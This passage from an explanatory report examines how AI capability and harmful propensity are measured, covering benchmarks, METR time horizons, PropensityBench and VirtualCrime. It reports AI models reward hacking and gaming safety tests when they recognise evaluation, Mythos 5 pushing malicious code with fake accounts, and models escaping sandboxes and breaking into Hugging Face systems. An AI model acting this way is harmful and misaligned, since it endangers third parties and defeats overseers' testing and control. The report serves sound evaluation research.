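so one more unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7 on every question. The research group Epoch AI uses a related method to combine many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. This gets rid of the arbitrary percentages, but the new unit has no everyday meaning, and the method works only if one number describes a model well. A model that is excellent at programming and poor at biology doesn't have a single ability in this sense. Changing the mixture of tasks could even reverse its rank against a model with the opposite strengths.

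### Full marks and wrong questions

A benchmark stops being informative when the best models get nearly everything right, which testers call saturation. On a 200-question test, scores of 98% and 99% differ by two questions, and a faulty answer key could account for both. A perfect score shows only a model's minimum ability, so Model C in the table might be slightly or vastly better than the hardest task requires.

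Even an unsaturated benchmark may measure the wrong thing. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what people take it to measure. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives a checklist for AI tests, which includes whether the tasks resemble real ones, whether one number for difficulty and one for ability are enough, and whether equal gaps between models can be interpreted the same way along the whole scale. An exam can fail the first requirement when students have practised on very similar questions, and AI developers can generate thousands of practice questions.

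Scores also depend on how testers run the evaluation. Before METR measures a model, its staff try it on a small set of practice tasks, choose a scaffold and fix problems unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the model six times on each task in a separate set, check that its token budget was large enough, and look for *reward hacks*, in which the model satisfies the marking program without doing the task. METR says the process takes at least one to two weeks.

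A benchmark score shows what a model achieved with a certain amount of help from its testers. A hurried tester who gave it less help could report a lower score for the same model, and someone who built a better scaffold after its release could raise the score. The model may be capable of more than its score shows, particularly if it recognised the test and held back. Reward hacks make a model look more able than it is.

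### A scale in hours

METR's *time horizon* is the best answer so far to the complaint that benchmark scores have no natural unit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the time humans typically take to complete the tasks that an AI model can complete with a 50% success rate. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, though the model may finish much faster.

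METR's researchers pay software engineers and other specialists to attempt each task and average the times of those who succeed. They run the AI on the same tasks. Then they fit a curve to its successes and failures:

log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(human time)

The horizon is the human time at which the log-odds of success are zero, meaning that success and failure are equally likely. Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and its odds of success halve each time a task doubles in length. Its chance of success is 50% on a two-hour task, 33% on a four-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task. On a half-hour task its chance is 80%, so its 80% time horizon is half an hour.

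*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November 2026 report for METR, found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The long-run trend had been slower, with METR (2026) estimating in January 2026 that horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, or grown between three and four times a year.

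A time horizon of 27 hours is far easier to understand than a score of 83%, but it is also easy to read too much into. METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, with no colleagues to consult. The people it times have little background in the project, like a new contractor, so an experienced employee might need much less time for the same work. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when the work was checked automatically. It expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

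In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons based on benchmarks with data on real work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found internally and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived those estimates from scores on Epoch's index, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. But METR's own caveats give reason to expect a gap in this direction.

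### How solid are the hours?

The estimated growth rate is more robust than the estimate of any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR had systematically timed people who were faster or slower than typical experts.

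If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor too, so the ratio between two models' horizons stays the same. An error that grows with the length of the task would distort the growth rate itself. METR may have introduced such an error, for example by hiring stronger people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this with the published data.

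Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian found a different problem when they reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 METR tasks. They estimated how difficult each task was for AI and compared this with how long it took people. Longer tasks were generally harder, but difficulty barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both tenfold increases as the same size.

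Hours are a proper scale for the length of a task, but not necessarily for capability. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially, but they warn that nobody knows the shape of the curve of difficulty against task length beyond about 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks now available. If the curve flattens again, horizons could rise sharply with little real progress. If it steepens, they could stall while models continue to improve.

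### Why measurement is getting harder

As models improve, METR needs longer tasks, which are expensive. It typically collects about four human attempts at each task, and four complete attempts at a 27-hour task take 108 hours of skilled work. In January 2026, only 5 of METR's 31 long tasks had times from human attempts, and the rest relied on estimates. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the full set of 228 tasks lacked usable human timings.

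Results based on few tasks are unstable. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of an earlier version of the test, counted only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for leading models, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a model's horizon considerably. Most of the 14 were cybersecurity exercises or machine-learning problems, which AI companies were already training their models to solve. A March 2026 note from METR (2026) named the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty, ahead of any statistical choice. Repeated runs add less information than independent runs would, because their results tend to agree. In Nguyen and Fithian's data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with the figure of about 60% expected if the runs had been independent.

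By early 2026 the old set of tasks was close to saturation. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that it considered measurements above 16 hours on those tasks unreliable.

Cotra, who works at METR, guessed in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be around 24 hours. After the result for Opus 4.6, that forecast looked much too low. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to the original guess, although it comes from different tasks, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable. One reading near the top of a saturated test could easily have misled a forecaster.

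The November report added harder tasks, including some that require judgement and that only humans can mark. On coding and optimisation, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled humans tested, which is a problem for a scale based on human performance. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were graded "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

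Those grades show improvement, but they are also ordinal, so nobody can say whether the step between them was as large as a doubling of the time horizon. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### If the scale were perfect

Some people compare METR's chart with the Keeling Curve, the long record of rising carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Nguyen and Fithian object that carbon dioxide is a physical quantity, while a time horizon is a statistical estimate. But even if capability were as easy to measure as carbon dioxide, that measurement alone would not be enough to estimate danger. Similarly, a climate scientist can't estimate flood damage from carbon dioxide levels without knowing how strongly the climate responds, who lives near the river and how high the levees are.

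It can be unclear whether greater capability makes an AI model more or less risky. People trust more capable models with more important work, so a failure does more harm, but such models may also fail less often and be harder to trick. Heim and Koessler noted in 2024 that nobody had the data to say which effect was larger for accidents and other unwanted behaviour.

The success rate that matters also depends on the harm. A thief who can try a thousand times without getting caught may be content with a model that succeeds once. The operator of a power station needs to know about rare failures, and a 50% time horizon gives almost no information about them. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, and very short ones. Even 1,000 independent runs without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate was below about 0.3%.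 Such tests are far too small to verify the aviation standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

Even a flawless capability test would also leave out propensity, because the testers set a task and want the model to do its best.

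## Can an AI system's tendency to cause harm be measured?

Researchers can measure how often an AI model does something harmful in test scenarios by giving it many chances and counting. The result is a percentage for that model in those scenarios. Nobody has a reliable way to convert it into a rate for ordinary use, because the scenarios are not a random sample of ordinary use and recent models often recognize signs that they are being tested.

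### How a propensity test works

A propensity test gives the model a task that it can finish in a permitted way or a harmful way. Both would work equally well, so lack of skill cannot explain a harmful choice. The testers vary the pressure to finish and record how often the model chooses the harmful way.

*PropensityBench*, which came out in November 2025, has 979 scenarios covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation (an AI copying or spreading itself without permission). Each scenario has six versions with different kinds of pressure, for a total of 5,874 tests. The harmful tools are dummies, so researchers can offer a model dangerous abilities that it does not have.

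In one cybersecurity scenario, the harmful tool gives the agent access to some log files by forcing higher access rights than the agent's role allows. The instructions forbid the tool by name and describe the damage it would do. The permitted tool returns an error every time, with a note that the cause is the system behind it, not the agent's actions. The agent can keep trying, give up or use the harmful tool.

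If the model doesn't use the harmful tool, it receives up to twelve increasingly urgent messages from progressively more senior people. Depending on the version, the messages concern a deadline, money, scarce computing resources, the model's possible replacement, an offer of more power or a lack of oversight. The score is the percentage of scenarios in which the model uses the harmful tool at any point.

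| Model | Before any pressure | By the end of the pressure | By the end, with a harmless-sounding tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% | 80.0% |
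| Average of all 12 models tested | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash had the third-lowest score before the pressure started and the second-highest by the end. A test without pressure would have ranked it among the safest models.

The researchers attribute the rise to pressure, but their design doesn't separate pressure from the effect of having more chances to cause harm. A model has at most 12 turns before the first message, but by the end it has had up to 156, and the permitted tool has failed repeatedly. If the messages had no effect and GPT-4o had a constant 4.7% chance of making a harmful choice at each of the 13 stages, its final score would be 1 − 0.953^13, or about 46%, almost exactly its actual score. The same calculation for Gemini 2.0 Flash gives 39%, half its actual score, so extra chances alone cannot explain that model's behaviour. More than 90% of GPT-4o's harmful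 choices also came straight after a new message, which suggests that the messages had some effect. A control group that received twelve neutral reminders would help to separate the two explanations.

### Are more capable models more dangerous?

*PropensityBench* compares each model's propensity score with its rating on LMArena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. The correlation was about 0.10, so the rating accounted for roughly 1% of the variation in propensity. The paper concludes that propensity is "largely decoupled" from general capability.

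Twelve models are too few to establish that. The 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.10 runs from about −0.5 to 0.6, so the true relationship could be fairly strong in either direction. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the more capable models came out slightly worse or slightly better. Its individual cases are more convincing. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 both had high ratings, but Gemini used the harmful tool in 79.0% of scenarios and Claude in 12.2%.

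*VirtualCrime* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured capability and propensity in the same runs. The researchers told eight models that they were in a simulation and assigned them crimes such as theft, smuggling and kidnapping. A separate model judged whether each action would work, and another updated the simulated world, including guards and police who tried to stop the crime. Each of the eight models attempted 40 tasks three times.

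The researchers measured capability as the average probability the judges gave that an action would at least partly succeed. They measured propensity by counting the runs in which the model used more force or destruction than the crime required. A thief who attacks a guard counts, because theft requires neither. A robber's threats don't count, because robbery involves force or the threat of it.

Two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored nearly the same on execution (85.2% and 84.2%), but Haiku did unnecessary harm in 22 of its 120 runs (18.3%) and Sonnet in 6 (5.0%). Across all eight models, execution and unnecessary harm were almost uncorrelated (rank correlation −0.02).

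Haiku and Sonnet were nearly equal in capability only when it was measured action by action. Haiku completed 62.2% of its crimes and Sonnet 14.2%, so Haiku was far ahead by that measure. If the eight models are ranked by completed crimes, the correlation between capability and unnecessary harm rises to about 0.33, although eight models are too few to prove much. How separate a model's propensity for harm looks from its capability therefore depends partly on which capability measure researchers choose.

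*VirtualCrime* measures how violently a model plays a criminal when researchers assign it that role, so it also provides little evidence about whether the model would commit crimes on its own initiative.

A model's answers about how it would behave are a poor guide to what it does, though asking is much easier than testing. In *PropensityBench*, models said when asked that the harmful tool was forbidden in more than 99% of scenarios, and then many of them used it. Tang and colleagues showed models logs of the models' own simulated crimes and asked whether they had produced the actions. Sonnet admitted to all of them in 87.5% of runs. That fell to 6.2% when the prompt presented the crimes as real and raised the question of responsibility, and in most of those runs the model refused to answer.

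### A scale for propensity

A percentage of harmful choices depends on how tempting the scenarios were, just as a benchmark score depends on how hard the tasks were. Item response theory, which separates ability from difficulty, can be adapted to propensities. In a common version, the chance that a model succeeds at a task is

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty.

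Because a model can have too much of a propensity as well as too little, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues gave each task an "ideal band" with a lower and an upper limit:

P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − b_low)) × σ(a(b_high − θ))

In this formula, θ is the model's position on a scale for a trait such as risk aversion, not a frequency. The first σ term is small if the model has too little of the trait, and the second is small if it has too much. The constant A makes the chance of success 100% in the middle of the band. The curve is steeper for narrow bands, which keeps the chance of success near one half at each limit.

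One example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best. On a scale where higher numbers mean more aversion to risk, the ideal band for this question runs from −3 to 1. With a basic steepness of 1, a model at −1 is practically certain to choose correctly. A model at 1 has about a 54% chance of doing so, and a very cautious model at 3 has about a 4% chance. If the upper limit is infinite, no amount of the trait is too much, and the formula becomes the ordinary one for ability.

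To try this out, the researchers had GPT-4.1 assign bands to easy multiple-choice questions using a written scoring guide. They then estimated the value of θ that best fitted each model's answers. They tested twelve models on four traits: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion and a tendency to answer questions beyond one's knowledge. When they instructed the models to show more or less of a trait, the estimates usually rose or fell with the instructed level, with correlations of 0.9 or higher for most combinations of model and trait.

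They also used these traits to predict which questions a model would get right. They scored the predictions by how often a randomly chosen success ranked above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. On six existing benchmarks, including questions from the SAT and the American law school admission test, adding propensities to capability-based predictions changed the score by only 0.0015 when the predictor had already learned from the same benchmarks. On a benchmark new to the predictor, adding propensities raised the score by 0.019 on average and improved the predictions for ten of the twelve models.

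That gain is small, but it came on unfamiliar tasks, and a danger metric would have to work on such tasks. The experiment did not test dangerous conduct, and a preference for red is very different from a willingness to sabotage. The estimates also changed with the instructions, so they apply to a model together with its prompt, and a developer who changes the prompt would have to measure again.

### Whose scenarios?

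To get from a test to the world, an analyst needs to know how often each situation comes up:

overall rate = Σ (share of use in a situation × rate of harmful choices in it)

Suppose an agent uses a harmful method in half of the tasks where the permitted method is blocked and someone is pressing it to finish, and never in other tasks. If one task in ten meets those conditions, the agent acts harmfully in 5% of all tasks. If one task in 100,000 does, the rate is one in 200,000. A propensity test that recreates those conditions would give 50% in both cases.

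*PropensityBench* blocks the permitted way to complete the task in every scenario. This is sensible for finding weaknesses, but it makes the scores useless as estimates of everyday behaviour. The overall score also gives the four domains equal weight. Under pressure, o4-mini used the harmful tool in 4.3% of biosecurity scenarios and 31.3% of cybersecurity ones, so its overall score of 15.8% would be misleading for both a biology laboratory and a software company. Language models wrote the scenarios, and 54 human reviewers checked them for realism and coherence, but a coherent scenario can still be very unlikely to occur.

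Small changes in wording also affect the score. When the researchers gave the harmful tool a harmless-sounding name, o4-mini's score rose from 15.8% to 59.3% (last column of the table), even though the tool did the same thing and the instructions still warned against it. It is hard to say which figure is right, because real software has both alarming and bland names, and nobody has counted how often an agent encounters each kind when it has an incentive to misuse a tool.

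The *Singapore Consensus* notes that simple design choices can greatly change the results of tests of AI systems' values. It calls the science of evaluating propensities "nascent" and warns that existing tests often generalise poorly to real use. They may also fail to capture abstract traits such as deception.

### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, in a test. A model may behave better when it suspects that someone is watching, as drivers do when they slow down for a speed camera, so its behavior in a test may be a poor guide to its behavior elsewhere.

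In November 2026, Anthropic published test results for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Researchers put the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed computing environment. It used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting* (2026). A gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance, even with only a hundred scenarios. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected a test, and Anthropic cautioned that this made its real-world behaviour harder to predict. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that in the institute's tests of a pre-release version, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might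 be in an alignment evaluation.

A low failure rate can be almost impossible to interpret when the model suspects in most runs that it is being tested. Take a hypothetical test in which a model is suspicious in 96% of runs and misbehaves in 3% of all runs. If suspicion has no effect, the model would also misbehave 3% of the time when it believed the situation was real. If it misbehaves only when it isn't suspicious, all the failures fall in the remaining 4% of runs, where its failure rate is 75%. If it misbehaves only because it thinks the situation isn't real, its failure rate in the real world could be zero.

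The testers could compare runs with and without suspicion, but only 40 out of 1,000 runs would be without it. Those 40 might also be unusual scenarios, such as ones with little to tempt the model. And a model does not always put its suspicion into words.

A better method is to vary the model's suspicion that it is being tested while keeping the scenario the same. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut, which the model took in 34% of runs. When peralice added a sentence stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the figure fell to 7%. The same sentence only lowered the figure for the previous version, Fable 5.1, from 57% to 53%.

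peralice calls these results tentative, since they come from a couple of days' work on one scenario. Other runs pointed the same way, though. Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of runs on a set of tests designed to tempt it, compared with about 30% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. On an ordinary programming benchmark that happened to have exploitable flaws, it did cheat. peralice's impression was that the two models exploited weak marking about equally often, and that Fable 5.2 had mainly become better at avoiding obvious traps.

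Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research, a research lab, also found evaluation awareness in Chinese models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. According to Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, levels had been close to zero a few months earlier and were now not far below those of American models.

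Models can also behave worse when they believe they are being tested. During one of UK AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), and the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test.

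Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that the attack would harm real people. This is a reason to doubt that the model would never have attacked anyone it believed to be real. The researchers recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, because a model that mistakes real victims for simulated ones is dangerous whatever its motives.

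Newer models behaved better in this kind of situation. UK AISI and Anthropic, which both investigated the incident, disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognised the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The two organisations could not settle the question from the failure rates alone.

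### What zero failures can prove

Some tests find no harmful behaviour in some models. UK AISI placed models partway through an act of sabotage and recorded how often they continued it. The rate was 7% for Claude Mythos Preview, 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and zero for Opus 4.7. UK AISI urged caution about these results because of evaluation awareness and because the tests covered only some kinds of misbehaviour.

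A model that never fails in testing can still fail many times in use. If a model fails with probability p on each occasion, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. With 3,000 tests and a failure rate of 0.1%, that chance is 0.999^3000, or about 5%. Testers who see no failures in 3,000 tests can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, when no failures are seen, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 3 divided by the number of tests.

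At 100 million uses a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean 100,000 daily failures. The true number might be far lower, or even zero, but the test could not show that. To be 95% confident of fewer than one failure a day on average, the testers would need about 300 million independent tests without a failure.

The tests must also be independent, and they rarely are. Suppose the 3,000 tests are really 100 scenarios repeated 30 times each, and the model does the same thing each time. The testers then have 100 pieces of evidence instead of 3,000, and the limit rises from 0.1% to about 3%, which means the model could fail up to 3 million times a day.

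Rare triggers also make this tendency hard to measure. If a model is used 100 million times a day and always misbehaves in a situation that comes up once in a million uses, it will misbehave about 100 times a day. Yet a test of 3,000 cases drawn at random from real use would have only a 0.3% chance of including that situation. Testers therefore look for scenarios that seem likely to cause trouble. They find more failures that way, but they no longer have a random sample from which to estimate the overall rate.

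Propensity tests are much better at showing that a model is unsafe than that it is safe, so even a small test can be very informative when it finds failures. Mythos 5's 39% result in the weakened sandbox didn't need thousands of runs to be alarming, and one attempted attack on a real software project was enough to show that such behaviour was possible.

### More realistic tests

One way to counter evaluation awareness is to make tests harder to tell apart from real work. Testers can build them from real tasks or look for misconduct in tests set up for other purposes. The Mythos 5 incident came to light in a capability test, as did a case in which testers had accidentally made a cybersecurity task impossible to solve. In the second case, which was much like a *PropensityBench* scenario because the permitted way to complete the task was blocked, the model kept trying to cheat and eventually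 ran code on an outside service to try to get into the testers' own systems. UK AISI says the attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

Realistic tests probably make a model less likely to suspect that it is being tested, but a completely convincing test would have to give the model a real opportunity to do harm, which no responsible tester would do. After the July incident, UK AISI tightened its security, sandboxing and monitoring. Such precautions protect the public, but a capable model may notice some of them.

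### Records of real use

Records of real use avoid much of the problem of choosing scenarios, because the users supply the situations. They also contain far more cases than any test. At 100 million uses a day, a behaviour that occurs once in 10 million uses would occur about ten times a day, though someone would still have to find those cases in the records.

Misbehavior is hard to detect. UK AISI used an automated monitor to look for cheating in the records of its own tests and described the results as lower bounds because the monitor could miss cases. False alarms are a bigger problem at the scale of a public product. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1,000 of 100 million uses. A monitor that catches 80% of those cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would produce 800 true alarms and about 100,000 false ones. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real, and people would have to check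 all of them or only a sample.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that tests before release remain necessary but that developers should rely more on gradual release, live records and incident handling. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) already combines different kinds of evidence in assessing Mythos Preview, including the model's relevant capabilities, patterns of use, experience with earlier models and monitoring during training.

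Gradual release works well for frequent, modest harms, because a company can learn from the first few cases and correct the model, but it works badly for a harm so severe that the first case is a disaster. An agent's past record also depends on its opportunities to cause harm. An agent that has behaved well for a year with access only to a calendar has had no chance to misuse a bank account.

### Looking inside the model

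Researchers can also study a model's internal activity while it works, which may reveal an unstated suspicion that it is being tested. For Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading this activity reviewed transcripts of Anthropic's behavioural tests. A judge then rated each transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings connected this awareness to a specific choice the model made.

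The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of the transcripts reached that level, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier Anthropic models. These readings are valuable because testers don't have to rely on what the model writes about itself. If accurate, they also make it harder to dismiss evaluation awareness as idle commentary.

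But the 43% does not measure how often the model misbehaves, and it cannot be used to correct a figure that does. A model that suspects a test might refuse a harmful request it would otherwise have accepted, or might only word its answer more carefully. cheema complains that Anthropic's report offers little or no estimate of how far awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic could find out more by running the same scenarios with the model's suspicion raised and lowered, as peralice did on a small scale. Until developers publish such comparisons, a fall from 39% to 3.1% could reflect a safer model, a more suspicious one or both.

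## Why does the danger of a model depend on where and how it is used?

An AI model's ability is only one of several conditions that must be met before it does harm. For misuse, someone must have access to the model and want to do damage, the right tools must be available, the safeguards must fail, and the target must be vulnerable. These other conditions can all change while the model stays the same, and nobody can observe all of them.

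### Between ability and harm

| Factor | What someone can observe | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Accounts, payments, download counts | Who is behind an account, and who runs a downloaded copy |
| Users' aims | The requests they type | What they will do with a harmless-looking answer |
| Users' knowledge and resources | How typical novices or experts perform in a trial | The skills, money and accomplices of a particular attacker |
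| Tools | The tools a developer supplies | Software that outsiders attach to the model |
| Safeguards | Refusals and filtering in tests | How they hold up against tricks nobody has tried |
| The target's defences | An organisation's own systems and known flaws | Flaws nobody has found, and neglected machines elsewhere |

A company that runs a model on its own servers can see every request, but it can't always tell which ones are harmful, because a fraudster and a marketing department may type the same thing. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that insiders can get around identity checks, authorisation and monitoring, so safeguards on the model do less to stop them.

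Safeguards are easier to test than intentions. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested twelve commercial models on chemical and biological topics. They measured how much hazardous knowledge each model disclosed, how well it resisted an automated attacker over several turns, and how usable its answers were when the attack succeeded. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in their resistance. When attacks on the most resistant models did succeed, the answers were no less usable.

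Some of the protection came from outside the models. Filters in the surrounding service silently dropped some exchanges, at rates of up to 78.6%. A company that offered the same model without the filters would be selling a more dangerous product with the same knowledge score.

### Is safety a property of the model?

In their March 2024 AI Snake Oil essay *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that most questions about AI safety can't be answered without specifying a context. They gave the example of a phishing email, which may say only that a deadline is close and that the reader should click on a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so the only way to make a model refuse to write all phishing emails is to make it refuse to write any emails.

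Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses work whether a person or a machine wrote the message. They made a similar argument about biological weapons, where most of an attacker's questions would concern ordinary laboratory work and the hardest steps would be physical.

They allowed some exceptions, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever the user does with it. They were writing mainly about misuse and thought the argument applied less strongly to accidents and other failures.

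*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, agrees that some safeguards belong in the product or its surroundings. But it argues that others belong in the model, and that blanket statements excluding either kind are unhelpful.

The phishing argument has also weakened as models do more of the work. An agent that collects personal details, writes the email and builds the fake login page handles the malicious part itself, so it has much better grounds for refusing than a chatbot asked for a single email. A careful attacker can still split the job among several accounts so that no single session contains the whole plan.

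A sufficiently capable model can even change its own context. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. During an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. Nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face, and the testers had meant the isolation to keep them harmless. Less capable models with the same tendency to cheat would probably have remained isolated.

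### When anyone can download the model

Developers of open-weight models publish the models' parameters (weights). Anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy, attach tools to it and retrain it to stop refusing requests. The developers cannot monitor how people use the copies or take them back.

Everyone who downloads an open-weight model deploys it in their own context. If a million people download it and one in 100,000 wants to do serious damage, ten malicious users will be free to choose their own tools and safeguards. Before release, the developer can limit what the model can do, but afterwards it has little influence over who uses the model or how. Capability tests should therefore count for more with an open-weight model than with one that stays on a company's servers.

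The developer of an open-weight model can also assess how much releasing it would add to the risk from what people can already get. Narayanan and Kapoor recommended assessing this *marginal risk*, and Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does so for Beam, an open-weight model from November. Beam scored 48.5% on a molecular biology test, compared with a reference figure of 33% for human experts, but seven of the twelve other open models in the comparison scored higher. The company rated Beam's effect on biological, chemical and cyber risk as "Limited", meaning it saw no material expansion of the threat relative to comparable open models.

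Reflection AI cautions that the biology test measures question answering, so its scores do not show whether a model can complete laboratory work or make a user better at experiments.

Marginal comparisons can miss accumulated risk when every developer measures against the latest rival. If each new open model raised an attacker's chance of success by 10% over the previous model, each release would look minor, but after ten releases the chance would be about 2.6 times the original. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as an internet search without AI, would show the accumulated increase.

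### What a model adds for whom

Uplift studies make this kind of comparison by testing people with and without an AI model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that safety researchers usually use the word "uplift" when they are concerned about risk, while others use it for any improvement in human performance.

CSIS argues that an impressive skill becomes a dangerous capability only when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". Its guide pictures an attacker climbing a ladder to a gate, the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible. Attackers start with some of the rungs, such as money, expertise, materials or staff, and a model may supply others. An explanation of uranium enrichment does little for someone with no uranium or centrifuges, but it could help a state with a civilian nuclear industry, which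 might be missing only some specialised knowledge.

An evaluator who follows this approach starts with a specific harm, a specific attacker and what that attacker already has. The evaluator then identifies the obstacle that the model weakens and measures the change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise. Finally, the evaluator records which obstacles remain and whether the same capability would also help defenders. Hugging Face, for example, used AI after the break-in to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days.

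The choice of attacker can reverse a conclusion about uplift. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of carrying out some attack from 1 in 100,000 to 4 in 100,000, and a well-equipped group's chance from 10% to 12%. The novice's chance quadruples and the group's rises by only a fifth, but the group's increase of two percentage points is about 670 times the novice's. If every attacker tried once, novices would add more danger in total only if they outnumbered such groups by more than about 670 to one.

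*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* makes a similar point about states. They may get less relative uplift because they are already capable, but a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms. The paper recommends reporting uplift separately for different groups of users. Results from a trial of students are weak evidence of how much a model would help a state laboratory.

### Novices in a laboratory

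According to METR (2026), in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It was unclear whether a novice with access to such a model could do the practical work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on laboratory tasks that modelled the steps in producing a virus. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

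Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Specialists and superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, had expected 27% and 12%. These forecasts came from *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, in which Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts.

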